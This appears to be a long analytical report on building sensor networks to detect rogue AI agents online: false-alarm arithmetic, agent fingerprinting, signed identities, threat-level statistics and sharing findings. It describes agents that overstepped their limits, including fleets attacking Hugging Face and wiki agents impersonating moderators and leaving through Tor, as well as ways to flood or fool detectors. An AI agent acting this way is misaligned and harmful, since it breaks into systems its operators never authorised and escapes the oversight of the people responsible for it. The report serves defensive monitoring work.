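| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 91% |

An alarm that is wrong half the time may still be wrong too often. Axelsson cites studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, which suggest that most would stop trusting such an alarm.

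High overall accuracy means little here, because a broken detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9999% of these interactions correctly. For the same reason, a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a sensor's test works.

The calculation also depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson groups ten log records into an event, because a typical intrusion affects about ten. If Palisade's interactions had come from 400,000 visits (an invented figure), a test that wrongly flagged 1 visit in 10,000 would have raised only 40 false alarms, and 17% of its alarms would have been right. False alarms also come in clumps. One botnet may trigger the test hundreds of times, and an analyst who recognises the botnet can dismiss all those alarms together.

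### Can a test be accurate enough?

Palisade's test flagged eight of more than eight million events, so even if all eight were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about one event in a million. But this low rate doesn't show that any of the eight was an agent, and one was probably a person who followed the injected text.

There is much less evidence for tests that only observe behaviour. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post on a test website. The agents pasted their text, filled in fields with code or typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys, while the students typed more slowly and less regularly. A program that combined such habits with details of the browser made no mistakes in testing.

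However, the test included only about 109 human sessions. A program that wrongly flagged 2.7% of human sessions would have a 5% chance of getting through all 109 without an error. To rule out an error rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, a test would need about three million human sessions without an error.

Detectors on working websites can be wrong far more often. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems were wrong about 7 to 15% of real traffic.

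### Visitors that resemble a rogue agent

Some false alarms come from visitors that aren't agents, and others from agents that have permission.

| Visitor | Why a sensor might flag it | What could distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| A script that a model wrote | Its commands are varied and correct | It can't handle a question its author didn't foresee |
| A person using a chatbot | A model writes the answers | Pauses for copying and pasting |
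| A hired security tester | The tester uses real attack methods, perhaps through an agent | A contract, or advance notice of the tester's addresses |
| A researcher's agent | It is an agent, and may be misbehaving as part of a test | A private address or code agreed beforehand |
| A search or shopping agent | It reads pages, fills in forms and may log in | A signed identity, and no attempt to use planted passwords |
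| A hoaxer | The visitor claims to be an AI | Proof from the company that ran the model |

A script written by a model may contain the model's typical phrases, even though no model is reading the honeypot's replies during the attack. If the honeypot renames a tool halfway through, the script will probably fail, while an agent can read the new name and continue.

Whether an alarm set off by a chatbot user is false depends partly on how "agent" is defined. A person who copies each reply into a chatbot and pastes back its answer is directing every step, so this isn't an agent. But if that person lets the model run commands for ten minutes between approvals, the setup is almost no different from an autonomous agent.

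Security scanning is common enough to affect how often an alarm would be wrong. In Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, security scanners account for 0.8% of bot activity, compared with 0.2% for AI crawlers that don't disclose their purpose. Researchers can more easily keep their own agents out of the count. Wang and colleagues gave each visitor a separate page with ten random characters in its address, and the site refused requests for any other page.

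Hoaxers are harder to exclude. When Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous agents, a reader suspected that people were posing as AI. Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. That style doesn't prove that an agent sent them, because a person can ask a chatbot to write an email. Many of the volunteers' finds from September 2026 also remain unconfirmed.

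### How much agent traffic is legitimate?

Published estimates of bot traffic in 2026 vary widely because they count different things. Osmonbekov reports Cloudflare's estimate that bots of all kinds made 57.5% of webpage requests in June. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) gives an estimate for AI bots alone. Many of these are crawlers, which download pages for training or search rather than carry out tasks for a particular person.

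Agents that use a browser on somebody's behalf are much rarer. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) found that these agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November, while bots made up 44%. Packer sells a service that detects agents, so had little reason to publish a low number. The figure leaves out assistants that fetch pages without a full browser, and the websites belonged to Packer's customers, who may have more trouble with bots than most.

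This small share is growing quickly. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which agent sessions rose by 88% in three weeks. A quarter of those sessions reached a checkout and a fifth submitted a form. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that the security company DataDome recorded 12.5 million requests from agentic browsers in August and 58.2 million in September.

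A third of the September requests came from Muse, Meta's personal agent, even though it became fully available only on the 22nd. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, and 8.9% went to login, payment, form and similar pages. An analyst looking for attackers might treat cloud addresses and visits to login pages as warning signs.

An "agent" alarm would be more reliable if more visitors were agents. Suppose a test catches every agent and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other visitors. If one visitor in a million is an agent, 1% of the test's alarms are right, but at Packer's level of 1 in 500, 95% are. If the test instead wrongly flagged 7% of other visitors, the lowest error rate from the Bamberg study, only about 3% of its alarms would be right at 1 in 500.

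These web figures don't apply directly to honeypots. A shopping agent has no reason to try passwords on a remote-login server, and it will never read a canary token in a company's private files. But it could easily visit a decoy shop that appears in search results, so an alarm there would be more likely to be wrong.

### Three ways for an alarm to be wrong

Suppose a network reports a rogue agent belonging to a particular company. The visitor may not have been an agent, or it may have been an agent with permission or somebody else's rogue agent. Better tests can reduce mistakes about whether a visitor is an agent, because researchers can try them on known agents and known people, but it is much harder to establish whether an agent had permission.

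Suppose an ordinary website has a million visitors, of whom 2,000 are agents and 10 of those agents are acting without authorisation. A test that catches every agent and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other visitors would raise about 2,100 alarms. Roughly 95% of those alarms would be for agents, but fewer than 0.5% would be for unauthorised ones.

A sensor can't distinguish the 10 from the other 1,990 if they send the same requests. A hired tester's agent could attack a company's server with the same commands as an agent that had gone beyond its instructions. Only a contract or a conversation would show the difference, and no sensor records those. Even a well-known crawler's purpose can be unclear. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that more than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that serve several purposes,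 and that website owners can't tell which purpose a visit serves.

A decoy's owner knows whether anybody had permission to enter, so the use of a planted password normally shows that the visitor lacked the owner's consent. It doesn't show whether the agent's operator had approved the attempt, so it can't distinguish a misused agent from a rogue one.

Somebody then has to ask the operator, who may have a reason to claim that the behaviour was authorised, or may not have a clear answer. For example, an instruction to find a statistic by any available means doesn't specify whether guessing a password is allowed. Researchers ran into the same problem with the Tencent fleet.

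Blaming the wrong company is easier to correct, because the accused company can search its records, but the mistake can be systematic. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use had identical browser details on a Mac. Atlas had run only on Macs, so the program that used browser details alone learned to label every visitor with those details as Atlas. A network using the same test would send complaints about Anthropic's agent to OpenAI.

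False names add to the confusion. Agents often name the wrong model, and some on the German wiki impersonated its moderators, according to collusion.wiki. Even a correct model name doesn't show who runs the agent.

### What a signed identity can prove

Honest operators can make their agents easier to recognise by signing their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a draft standard for this, known as Web Bot Auth. It works like this:

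1. An operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website and an expiry time, and the request includes the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. The website can then recognise later visits that use the same key address, and allow, limit or block them.

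A forger can copy an agent's name but can't produce a new signature without the private key. However, someone who obtains a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the website's name, it will work for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can also limit a signature to a single page.

Several large companies have adopted the system. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default. CHEQ reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026 and that Google began in June. But Lumar describes the system as niche on the open web.

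Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can avoid it. An operator can also abandon one key address and set up another. Honest operators may see little benefit in signing, too. In one of the emails that Schneier published, the sender complains that websites gave a self-declared AI the same refusal as an undeclared scraper. Web Bot Auth works only for web requests, so it can't identify an agent that logs in to a server over SSH.

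Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized." A rogue agent could send signed requests if its developer's equipment signs everything that leaves the network. The signature would still be useful, because it would identify the developer from the first suspicious request. If an agent found another way out of the network, as those on the German wiki did through Tor, its requests would be unsigned.

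*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a card stating an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. If the card lists price comparison as the agent's purpose and the agent tries a stolen password, a sensor could detect the contradiction. The card would provide some information about permission, but only the operator's general description of the agent, not what the operator approved in a particular case.

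Signatures could also reduce the number of alarms that need investigation. In the example with 2,000 agents, suppose that 1,500 of the authorised ones sign their requests and behave as their cards describe. Setting aside the alarms about those agents leaves 600, of which 10 concern unauthorised agents. The share of alarms that are right rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, but there are still 59 wrong alarms for every right one.

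### False alarms on purpose

An attacker could flood the network with false alarms before a real operation. Axelsson repeats old security advice that intruders should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, because guards are then used to false alarms. If a network normally raises 10 correct alarms a month and an attacker adds 990 false ones, only 1% of the alarms are correct. The attacker could set off the false alarms by running a cheap real agent against the decoys, without having to imitate one.

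Someone who wanted to discredit the network could fake a rogue agent, wait for a public warning and then reveal the hoax. A company could also try to frame a competitor by attacking decoys with an agent that runs on the competitor's model. The fingerprint would correctly identify the model but mislead investigators about who was responsible.

There is no well-documented case of a hoaxer deliberately setting off a sensor for AI agents, but attackers have corrupted honeypot records by feeding them the addresses of legitimate companies. Publishing the network's methods would help hoaxers. Axelsson warns that intruders can learn the detection rules in a commercial product and change their behaviour to avoid them. A hoaxer could use the same rules to set off an alarm.

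Operators could keep some decoys secret to help them detect a flood of false alarms. If alarms surge at the well-known decoys but not at the secret ones, the operators have reason to suspect a flood. This isn't proof, because a real agent working from a public list would produce the same pattern. The operators could also group alarms that share an address, method or target, so that 990 copies of one visit count as one case.

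### Requiring independent signs

A network can reduce accidental false alarms by requiring two signs of an agent before it raises an alarm. Suppose each of two tests wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 interactions. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only 1 in a million interactions. On Palisade's 8.13 million interactions, this would cut the false alarms from about 8,100 to about eight. But the network would also miss more agents. If each test independently catches 80% of agents, only 64% will set off both tests, or about five of the eight agents.

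The benefit depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If one in ten visitors that fool the first test also fools the second, the combined error rate is 1 in 10,000, and the number of false alarms goes back up to 813. Fast replies and regular timing are a poor pair because an ordinary script can easily show both. A better pair is a correct answer to an unexpected question and the later use of a canary token from another site.

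Reworr and Volkov use this kind of rule. They call a visitor a "confirmed" agent only if it passes both the injection test and the timing test. Even a confirmed agent may have been acting with its operator's permission.

The operators could also wait for further alarms before responding, though this would give a real attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring signals makes a detector useless, so it proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. A repeated alarm adds little information if it comes from the same script making the same mistake, so the operators would need to check whether the visitor had done something new.

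The best second sign against a deliberate hoax comes from a source the visitor can't control. For example, a developer could find the same commands in its own logs, or a victim could report the theft of the same credentials. OpenAI and Hugging Face made that kind of match in July 2026. The developer's records may also include the agent's instructions, which are the most direct evidence of what it had permission to do.

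## How could sightings be combined into one threat level?

Analysts could turn a sensor network's records into a threat level by merging duplicates, grouping visits by operator, and comparing the resulting rate with the network's past rates. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on what they count as one event and how serious they consider each event. Security organisations have published such levels since at least 1998, and a common complaint is that readers can't act on a colour alone.

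### From records to a rate

The work has five steps:

1. Remove duplicates. One login attempt may leave several log entries, so analysts merge them into a single visit.
2. Group visits by operator. Visits that share an address, a stolen key or an unusual phrase probably have the same operator. Analysts can then count one *sighting* for each operator at each sensor on each day.
3. Divide by *sensor-days*. A sensor-day is one sensor working for one day, so 200 sensors that work for four weeks provide 5,600.
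4. Weight by severity, so that using a planted password counts for more than asking for a software version.
5. Compare the result with a baseline, which is the usual rate for the same sensors.

In this invented example, a network doubles its sensors after four weeks.

| | First four weeks | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensors | 200 | 400 |
| Records flagged as agents | 1,200 | 8,000 |
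| Visits, without duplicates | 150 | 1,000 |
| Sightings, grouped by operator | 56 | 113 |
| Sensor-days | 5,600 | 11,200 |
| Sightings per 1,000 sensor-days | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Ordinary visits doubled from 150 to 300 because there were twice as many sensors. The other 700 visits came from one operator, whose 700 agents all reached the same sensor on the same day. The rate hardly changed, even though the number of recorded visits rose nearly sevenfold.

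The number of different operators needs separate treatment because one operator often visits many sensors. Doubling the sensors therefore reveals fewer than twice as many operators, so dividing by sensor-days would make the threat appear to fall as the network grows. Analysts can instead count operators on a fixed set of sensors and leave out new sensors until they have their own baseline.

Decoys in commercial clouds can attract far more traffic than identical ones elsewhere, as in the *OllamaDrama* study, so adding sensors mainly in those clouds would raise the combined threat level even if agent activity had not changed. Analysts can avoid this by calculating a rate for each type of location and combining the rates in fixed proportions.

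### One event or 700

The number of sightings depends heavily on what is counted as one. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. Someone measuring how often developers lose control of their agents would count one event, while a security team that has to block the traffic might count 700.

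Counting victims can inflate a total in the same way. On 13 November 2026, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A network could publish the number of incidents and the size of the largest one, so readers can tell 700 separate operators from one operator with 700 agents.

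Grouping by operator is also becoming harder. According to threat analysts in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so analysts can't rely on an attacker's tools to identify them. One operator could then look like several. Analysts are also likely to merge unrelated operators who use the same software, such as ARTEX, which *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names as the attack program receiving the most attention. Publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a single count. The high count would merge only visits that share a stolen key or an address, and the low count would also merge visits with similar behaviour.

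### How weights can change the answer

A count of incidents can stay flat while their severity rises. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. It classed 204 of them as "nationally significant", up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that calls for the centre's support did not increase.

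Suppose the total was also 429 in the earlier year. The weighted total then rises by 22% if a significant incident counts as two ordinary ones, and by 84% if it counts as ten. No measurement establishes how many ordinary break-ins equal one serious one, so neither weight is wrong. A network would have to choose its weights before it had results and publish the unweighted counts beside the threat level. Otherwise, it could adjust the weights to produce the trend it wanted.

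### What zero sightings mean

A network for rare agents will often have nothing to report, which is still evidence. Let *r* be the chance of a sighting on any one sensor-day. The chance of no sightings in *N* independent sensor-days is (1 − *r*)^*N*, or about *e*^(−*rN*) when *r* is small. This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

*r* ≈ 3 / *N*

If 200 sensors record nothing for 90 days, *N* is 18,000 and the bound is 1.7 sightings per 10,000 sensor-days. At any higher rate, the network would have had at least a 95% chance of recording something. But the network could record nothing even at a rate that averages three sightings every 90 days, so a count of zero doesn't establish that there were no agents.

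Finding no agents in a small study rules out much less than finding none in a large one. The two dedicated detectors on Hammouchi and Lenzini's single server recorded no agents in eight weeks (56 sensor-days), which is compatible with a detectable visit about every 19 days.

The bound covers only agents that behave in the way the sensors are designed to detect. If the test recognises half of the agents that visit, the bound on visits doubles to 3.3 per 10,000 sensor-days. If agents go straight to chosen companies or post on old wikis, an empty log from a set of login servers doesn't limit how many of them there could be.

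The sensor-days also have to be independent. If all 200 sensors are in one block of addresses, and any agent that visits one visits them all, they provide no more information about the rate at each sensor than one machine would. *N* is then only 90, and the bound rises to one visit per sensor every 30 days. Spreading the same number of sensors across countries and types of service makes a count of zero more informative.

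### Detecting a change

Once a network has a baseline, its analysts have to decide when a busy week is more than chance. Waiting for one extreme week works for sudden surges, but can miss a modest rise that continues for months. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, detects these by adding up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − *m* − *k*)

Here *x_t* is the number of sightings in week *t*, *m* is the baseline and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total *S* never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out a later rise in sightings. An alarm goes off when *S* reaches a chosen threshold, *h*.

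Suppose the baseline is 4 sightings a week and the allowance is 1. Each week, analysts subtract 5 from the number of sightings and add the result to a running total.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With a threshold of 6, the alarm goes off in week 7. A rule that required 10 sightings in a single week would have missed the rise, because no week had more than 7. With a threshold of 3, the alarm would have gone off in week 5, but a lower threshold produces more alarms by chance. The next table gives the averages if sightings are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

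| Threshold | Wait for a false alarm when nothing has changed | Delay after the rate rises from 4 to 7 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| 6 | 67 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

Doubling the threshold delays the warning by about ten days and makes false alarms almost five times rarer. That is probably worthwhile for a published threat level, since each false alarm makes readers trust it less. A developer checking its own agents might prefer the lower threshold, because a false alarm would take up only an hour of staff time.

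These averages depend on the earlier grouping. If analysts counted a fleet of 700 agents as 700 sightings, one operator would set off either alarm immediately. The baseline also has to stay fixed for a while. If analysts recalculated it every week from the latest data, a slow rise would become part of the baseline and the alarm might never go off.

### Levels that already exist

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs the volunteer sensor network DShield, publishes *Infocon*, a four-colour scale for the condition of the internet. Green means normal, yellow means a significant new threat, orange means a major disruption to connections is imminent or under way, and red means a large part of the internet has lost its connection.

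The centre decides the colour by adding points for a threat's features and subtracting points for anything that makes a warning less necessary. A score of 6 means yellow and 10 means orange. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software, let attackers run their own code remotely (2 points). Attackers were already using it (2), patches were not readily available (2), and the affected software was widespread (1), which adds up to at least 7. Johannes Ullrich of the centre explains in *Log4j* (2021) that it moved to yellow on 10 December 2021, for the first time in about two years.

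Under the same rules, a threat loses a point once mainstream media have covered it and another once the affected software's maker has published a good workaround. These deductions would lower Log4Shell's score from 7 to 5, below yellow, even if attackers were using it as much as before. This is deliberate, because the scale reports "change," not "steady-state", as Ullrich puts it. A change-based scale suits urgent warnings but would be a poor measure of how common AI agents are. If their activity rose by 5% a month, it would be almost six times as high after three years, but each month's rise might be too small to change the colour.

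The scale has also rarely changed. The centre's partial history lists 26 moves to yellow between September 2002 and May 2017, including five in the last five months of 2005. In January 2010, readers asked why the scale was still green when attackers were exploiting an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer. Hofman (2010), in *Why not Yellow?*, replied that the centre's definitions differed from those of other organisations. Among security companies, McAfee was then at "Critical", and Symantec and Trend Micro were at "Elevated".

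Governments usually set terrorism threat levels by judgement, not by a formula. Britain has five levels, which express how likely intelligence analysts think an attack is. The US introduced a five-colour scale in 2002, but the national level never reached either of the two lowest colours, and people have no reason to check a level that never falls. In 2011 the US replaced the scale with alerts that each describe a particular threat and expire on a set date.

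Disease surveillance is a closer model for a sensor network, because health agencies also work with several incomplete sources. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks influenza through doctor's visits, laboratory tests, hospital admissions and deaths. It reports flu-like illness as a share of all visits to participating doctors, so recruiting more doctors doesn't automatically raise the figure. It then compares that share with a threshold set two standard deviations above the average for weeks when little influenza was circulating.

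Using several sources also protects against the failure of any one of them. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza from internet searches, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate for the US reached about twice the CDC's. Analysts could detect the error because the CDC was still collecting reports from doctors. A network for AI agents could keep separate baselines for honeypots, canary tokens and public-record searches, and raise the threat level only when at least two are unusually high. If each had a 5% chance of being high in a normal week and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be high about every seven weeks, but at least two would be high in the same week only about once every two and a half years.

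The anonymous *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an existing index for rogue AI, does none of this. It scores ten abilities, such as replication and earning money, from 1 to 10 and adds up the scores. In June 2026 the total was 60 out of 100. Each score depends on the strongest news item so far, so the total can't fall, even after a year without incidents. The items also include a contained university experiment and an AI agent that hired staff for a café, neither of which is a rogue agent on the internet. The site calculated that "self-sustaining" agents would probably arrive on 16 August. It got that date by using the speed of past rises to project when its total would reach 75, without counting any agents.

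### What readers should do at each level

In 2008, a proposal for another cybersecurity colour code led to a discussion on a security mailing list. In *Re: Project Chroma*, Kletnieks (2008) argued that the most useful part of the SANS scale was the detailed article that came with each change, because a service had to provide "actionable information" to be more useful than a colour of the day.

The usual answer is to attach actions to each level. The US military did this early on. Nextgov's *Cyberattacks spur new warning system* (1998) describes a scale at US Strategic Command that called for stronger physical and electronic protection as the level rose. Systematic attacks produced a higher level than isolated attempts. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that helps American state and local governments, has a more detailed version. In Center for Internet Security's *Alert Level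 Information*, each of five levels has its own list:

| Level | Threat | Some of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Only background activity | Keep patching, review access every quarter |
| Blue | Credible signs of opportunistic attacks | Check exposed systems and backups, keep logs longer |
| Yellow | Confirmed attackers targeting particular governments | Add detection for this threat, restrict risky access |
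| Orange | Widespread effects | Isolate affected systems, preserve evidence |
| Red | Large coordinated attack | Take non-essential systems offline |

A town's IT department could follow this list without understanding the threat in detail. The list works partly because all its readers have similar systems and the same job.

A warning network for AI agents would have more varied readers, and different kinds of agent require different responses. If attacks with a known harness increase, companies should patch their systems and search their logs for signs of that harness. If traces of a stray fleet appear on public websites, AI developers should check which tests they are running. An agent without an operator would mainly concern the cloud companies that might be renting it computers. A single level could also hide a change. If sightings of misused agents fell by 20 in a month while sightings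 of stray ones rose from 0 to 20, the total would stay the same. A separate level for each of the three kinds of agent, with its own actions, would avoid both problems. The network would also need a fourth category for sightings it couldn't classify, which could easily be the largest.

### Checking the level against reported break-ins

A sensor network's threat level can be wrong even if every calculation is right, so analysts should compare it with measures that don't depend on its sensors. Two such measures rose in the autumn of 2026.

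The NCSC announced on 24 November that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It based this on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors, but Martin gives no counts, so nobody could compare the size of the rise with one measured by a sensor network. The centre also said that current attack programs are noisy and easy to detect, but future ones may not be. If attackers switched to quieter tools, a sensor-based threat level could fall while attacks continued.

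The table uses reports of unauthorised access to personal data that businesses made directly to Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026). The last column is a cumulative sum with the first three months as the baseline (171 reports a month) and an allowance of 7.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 0 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
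| June | 185 | 6.2 | 7 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 41 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 98 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 223 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | not calculated for a part month |

With a common threshold of five standard deviations (about 65 reports), the alarm would have gone off on the August figures, before the October surge. That is encouraging for the method, but three months is a very short baseline, and it is easy to choose settings that work when the outcome is already known.

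The fivefold jump in the daily rate from September to October may overstate the rise in attacks. The commission notes that when a company pays another to handle its data, both may report the same event. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. However, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. A private survey by MM Research Institute counted 237 breach cases in all of November, 52 of them at business cloud services. That is far below the commission's total for half of October, but differences in what each counts as a case could explain much of the gap.

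More important, neither country counted AI agents. *Double Trouble* says only that AI is thought to have helped in many of the Japanese breaches. The same limitation applies to a Reuters survey reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026), in which 16 security companies said breaches had increased by 30% to 100%. Some blamed AI, but they also sell protection against it, and not all the companies surveyed agreed that the industry was struggling to keep up.

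All three measures show an increase in break-ins in 2026, and the British and Japanese ones show it at roughly the same time. If a sensor network had recorded a similar rise in misused agents from September, that would have been good evidence that its threat level was tracking something real. If the level had stayed flat, analysts would have had to find out whether the agents were choosing targets unlike the decoys or whether people with ordinary tools caused most of the extra break-ins. Analysts could not use any of these measures to check a threat level for rogue agents, which may break into very few systems and whose victims may never report that an AI was responsible.

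## How would findings be shared, and with whom?

Security teams already have standard formats and trusted groups for sharing signs of an attack, and a network that detects AI agents could use most of them. But the formats have no agreed place to record which model was involved or whether anybody authorised the agent. A bigger problem is that organisations gain little from reporting findings and worry about the consequences. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents weeks or months late, and OpenAI confirmed the German wiki case only after outsiders published it.

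### How threat intelligence moves today

Suppose a bank finds that one internet address is trying stolen passwords on its login page. Its security team writes an *indicator*, a shareable sign of hostile activity, in a format called STIX that other organisations' software can read. A server shares the indicator with other members of a group through a companion protocol, TAXII. Their software collects it and can block the address without anyone reading the record. Many teams instead use MISP, a free program that stores such records and exchanges them with other MISP installations. MISP also lets recipients mark an indicator as a false positive, which would be useful because sightings of AI agents are uncertain.

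The sender adds a Traffic Light Protocol label to show who may see the information. Red means only the people who received it, amber means their organisation and any clients who need it, green means the wider security community, and clear means anyone. The labels aren't legally binding, so they work best among organisations that expect to deal with each other again.

Organisations exchange much of their information about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which serves one industry, such as banking or electricity. This works for tracking attackers who specialise in banks, but OpenAI's stray agents used old wikis, a link scanner and university link shorteners. The owners of these services don't share an industry, and some have no security staff.

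Governments also collect and redistribute reports. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles information about threats to AI systems. The agency combines and checks what companies send, removes identifying details and adds context before deciding what defenders should do.

### One sighting as a record

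The table shows how an analyst might report an invented visit to a decoy MCP server in the current version of STIX.

| Information | Example | Place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 03:12 to 03:25 | Standard fields |
| Source address | 203.0.113.7 | Standard object |
| Actions | Listed the tools, then tried a fake cloud key | Standard objects |
| Searchable sign | An odd phrase in the visitor's notes | Indicator |
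| Type of visitor | AI agent | No dedicated field |
| Model | DeepSeek V4.1, by its own account | Could go under "software", but with no field for how the analyst identified it |
| Harness | OpenCode, judging by its time limits | Could go under "tool", with the same gap |
| Authorisation | Refused by the decoy's owner, unknown for the agent's operator | No dedicated field |
| Confidence | Agent 90%, model 70% if it was an agent | One number for each object |
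| Sharing limit | Amber | Standard marking |

STIX has a confidence field, from 0 to 100, but a sighting of an agent contains several claims that can be wrong separately. In the example, the analyst is 90% sure that the visitor was an agent and 70% sure that, if it was, it ran on DeepSeek V4.1, so she is only 63% sure of both (0.9 × 0.7). If the record gives only the 90, someone may accuse DeepSeek without enough evidence, while a recipient who sees only the 63 may ignore a fairly reliable sighting. The analyst can split the record into several linked objects, each with its own confidence value, but recipients' software has to know which claim each value refers to.

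Whether an agent was authorised is harder to record because the answer can change. Hugging Face would have written "unknown" on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI could have supplied the answer a few days later. STIX allows updated versions of a record, so the two companies could have corrected it. However, its "threat actor" object, used for attackers, is meant for people or groups with malicious intent. Using it for OpenAI's test agents would have implied that OpenAI had such intent.

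None of this requires a new format, since users can add their own fields to STIX, but they would have to agree on the names first. If one network lists Claude Code as a harness and another lists it as malware, a search across both will miss the connection.

### The American record

Since 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security has run a large automatic sharing programme called Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets companies and government agencies exchange indicators free of charge through STIX and TAXII. In 2020, the department's inspector general found that CISA, which runs the programme, had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, partly because few participants contributed indicators. A second report in 2024 found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. An important reason was that one federal agency had stopped contributing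 because of security concerns.

We can infer almost nothing about the number of attacks from a drop of that size. A sensor network for detecting AI agents could have the same problem if one cloud company ran most of its sensors, so it should publish how many organisations contributed to each total.

The legal basis for sharing in the United States is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of cyber threats with the government or each other. The law expired at the end of September 2025 and has since continued only through short extensions, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to ban government pressure over online speech. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let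 the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 11 December 2026. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) describes an attempt to add a 10-year renewal to the annual defence bill.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than supporters of the law feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would matter more for AI agents than for ordinary hacking, because most arrangements for sharing findings about agents would be new.

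Daniel also thinks the law's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would benefit from an update. The wiki agents posted on a site that anyone could edit, so a lawyer might reasonably doubt that a record of their posts counts as a sign of a cyber threat under those definitions.

### Why companies hold back

An organisation that shares a sighting pays the cost, while others receive most of the benefit. Suppose a group has 50 companies, and writing up one incident costs a company $2,000 in staff time but saves each of the other 49 companies $100. The group gains $2,900, but the company that did the work loses $2,000. If every member reasons this way, they all wait for others to report. This is *free-riding*, and it fits the inspector general's finding that most participants in the federal programme received indicators without contributing any.

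The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with free-riding by requiring members to contribute. A sensor network can do this more easily, because hosting a sensor is itself a contribution and the data goes to the collector automatically. But somebody still has to decide to release a developer's internal logs or a victim's private records.

Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court or in the press. A victim may have to admit that its security failed, and a developer may have to admit that its agent broke into somebody's system. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend the 2015 law's protections. These groups would benefit from less liability, but the inspector general's figures show that companies were reluctant to contribute even while the law was fully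 in force, so legal protection may be necessary but not enough.

### What developers disclosed, and when

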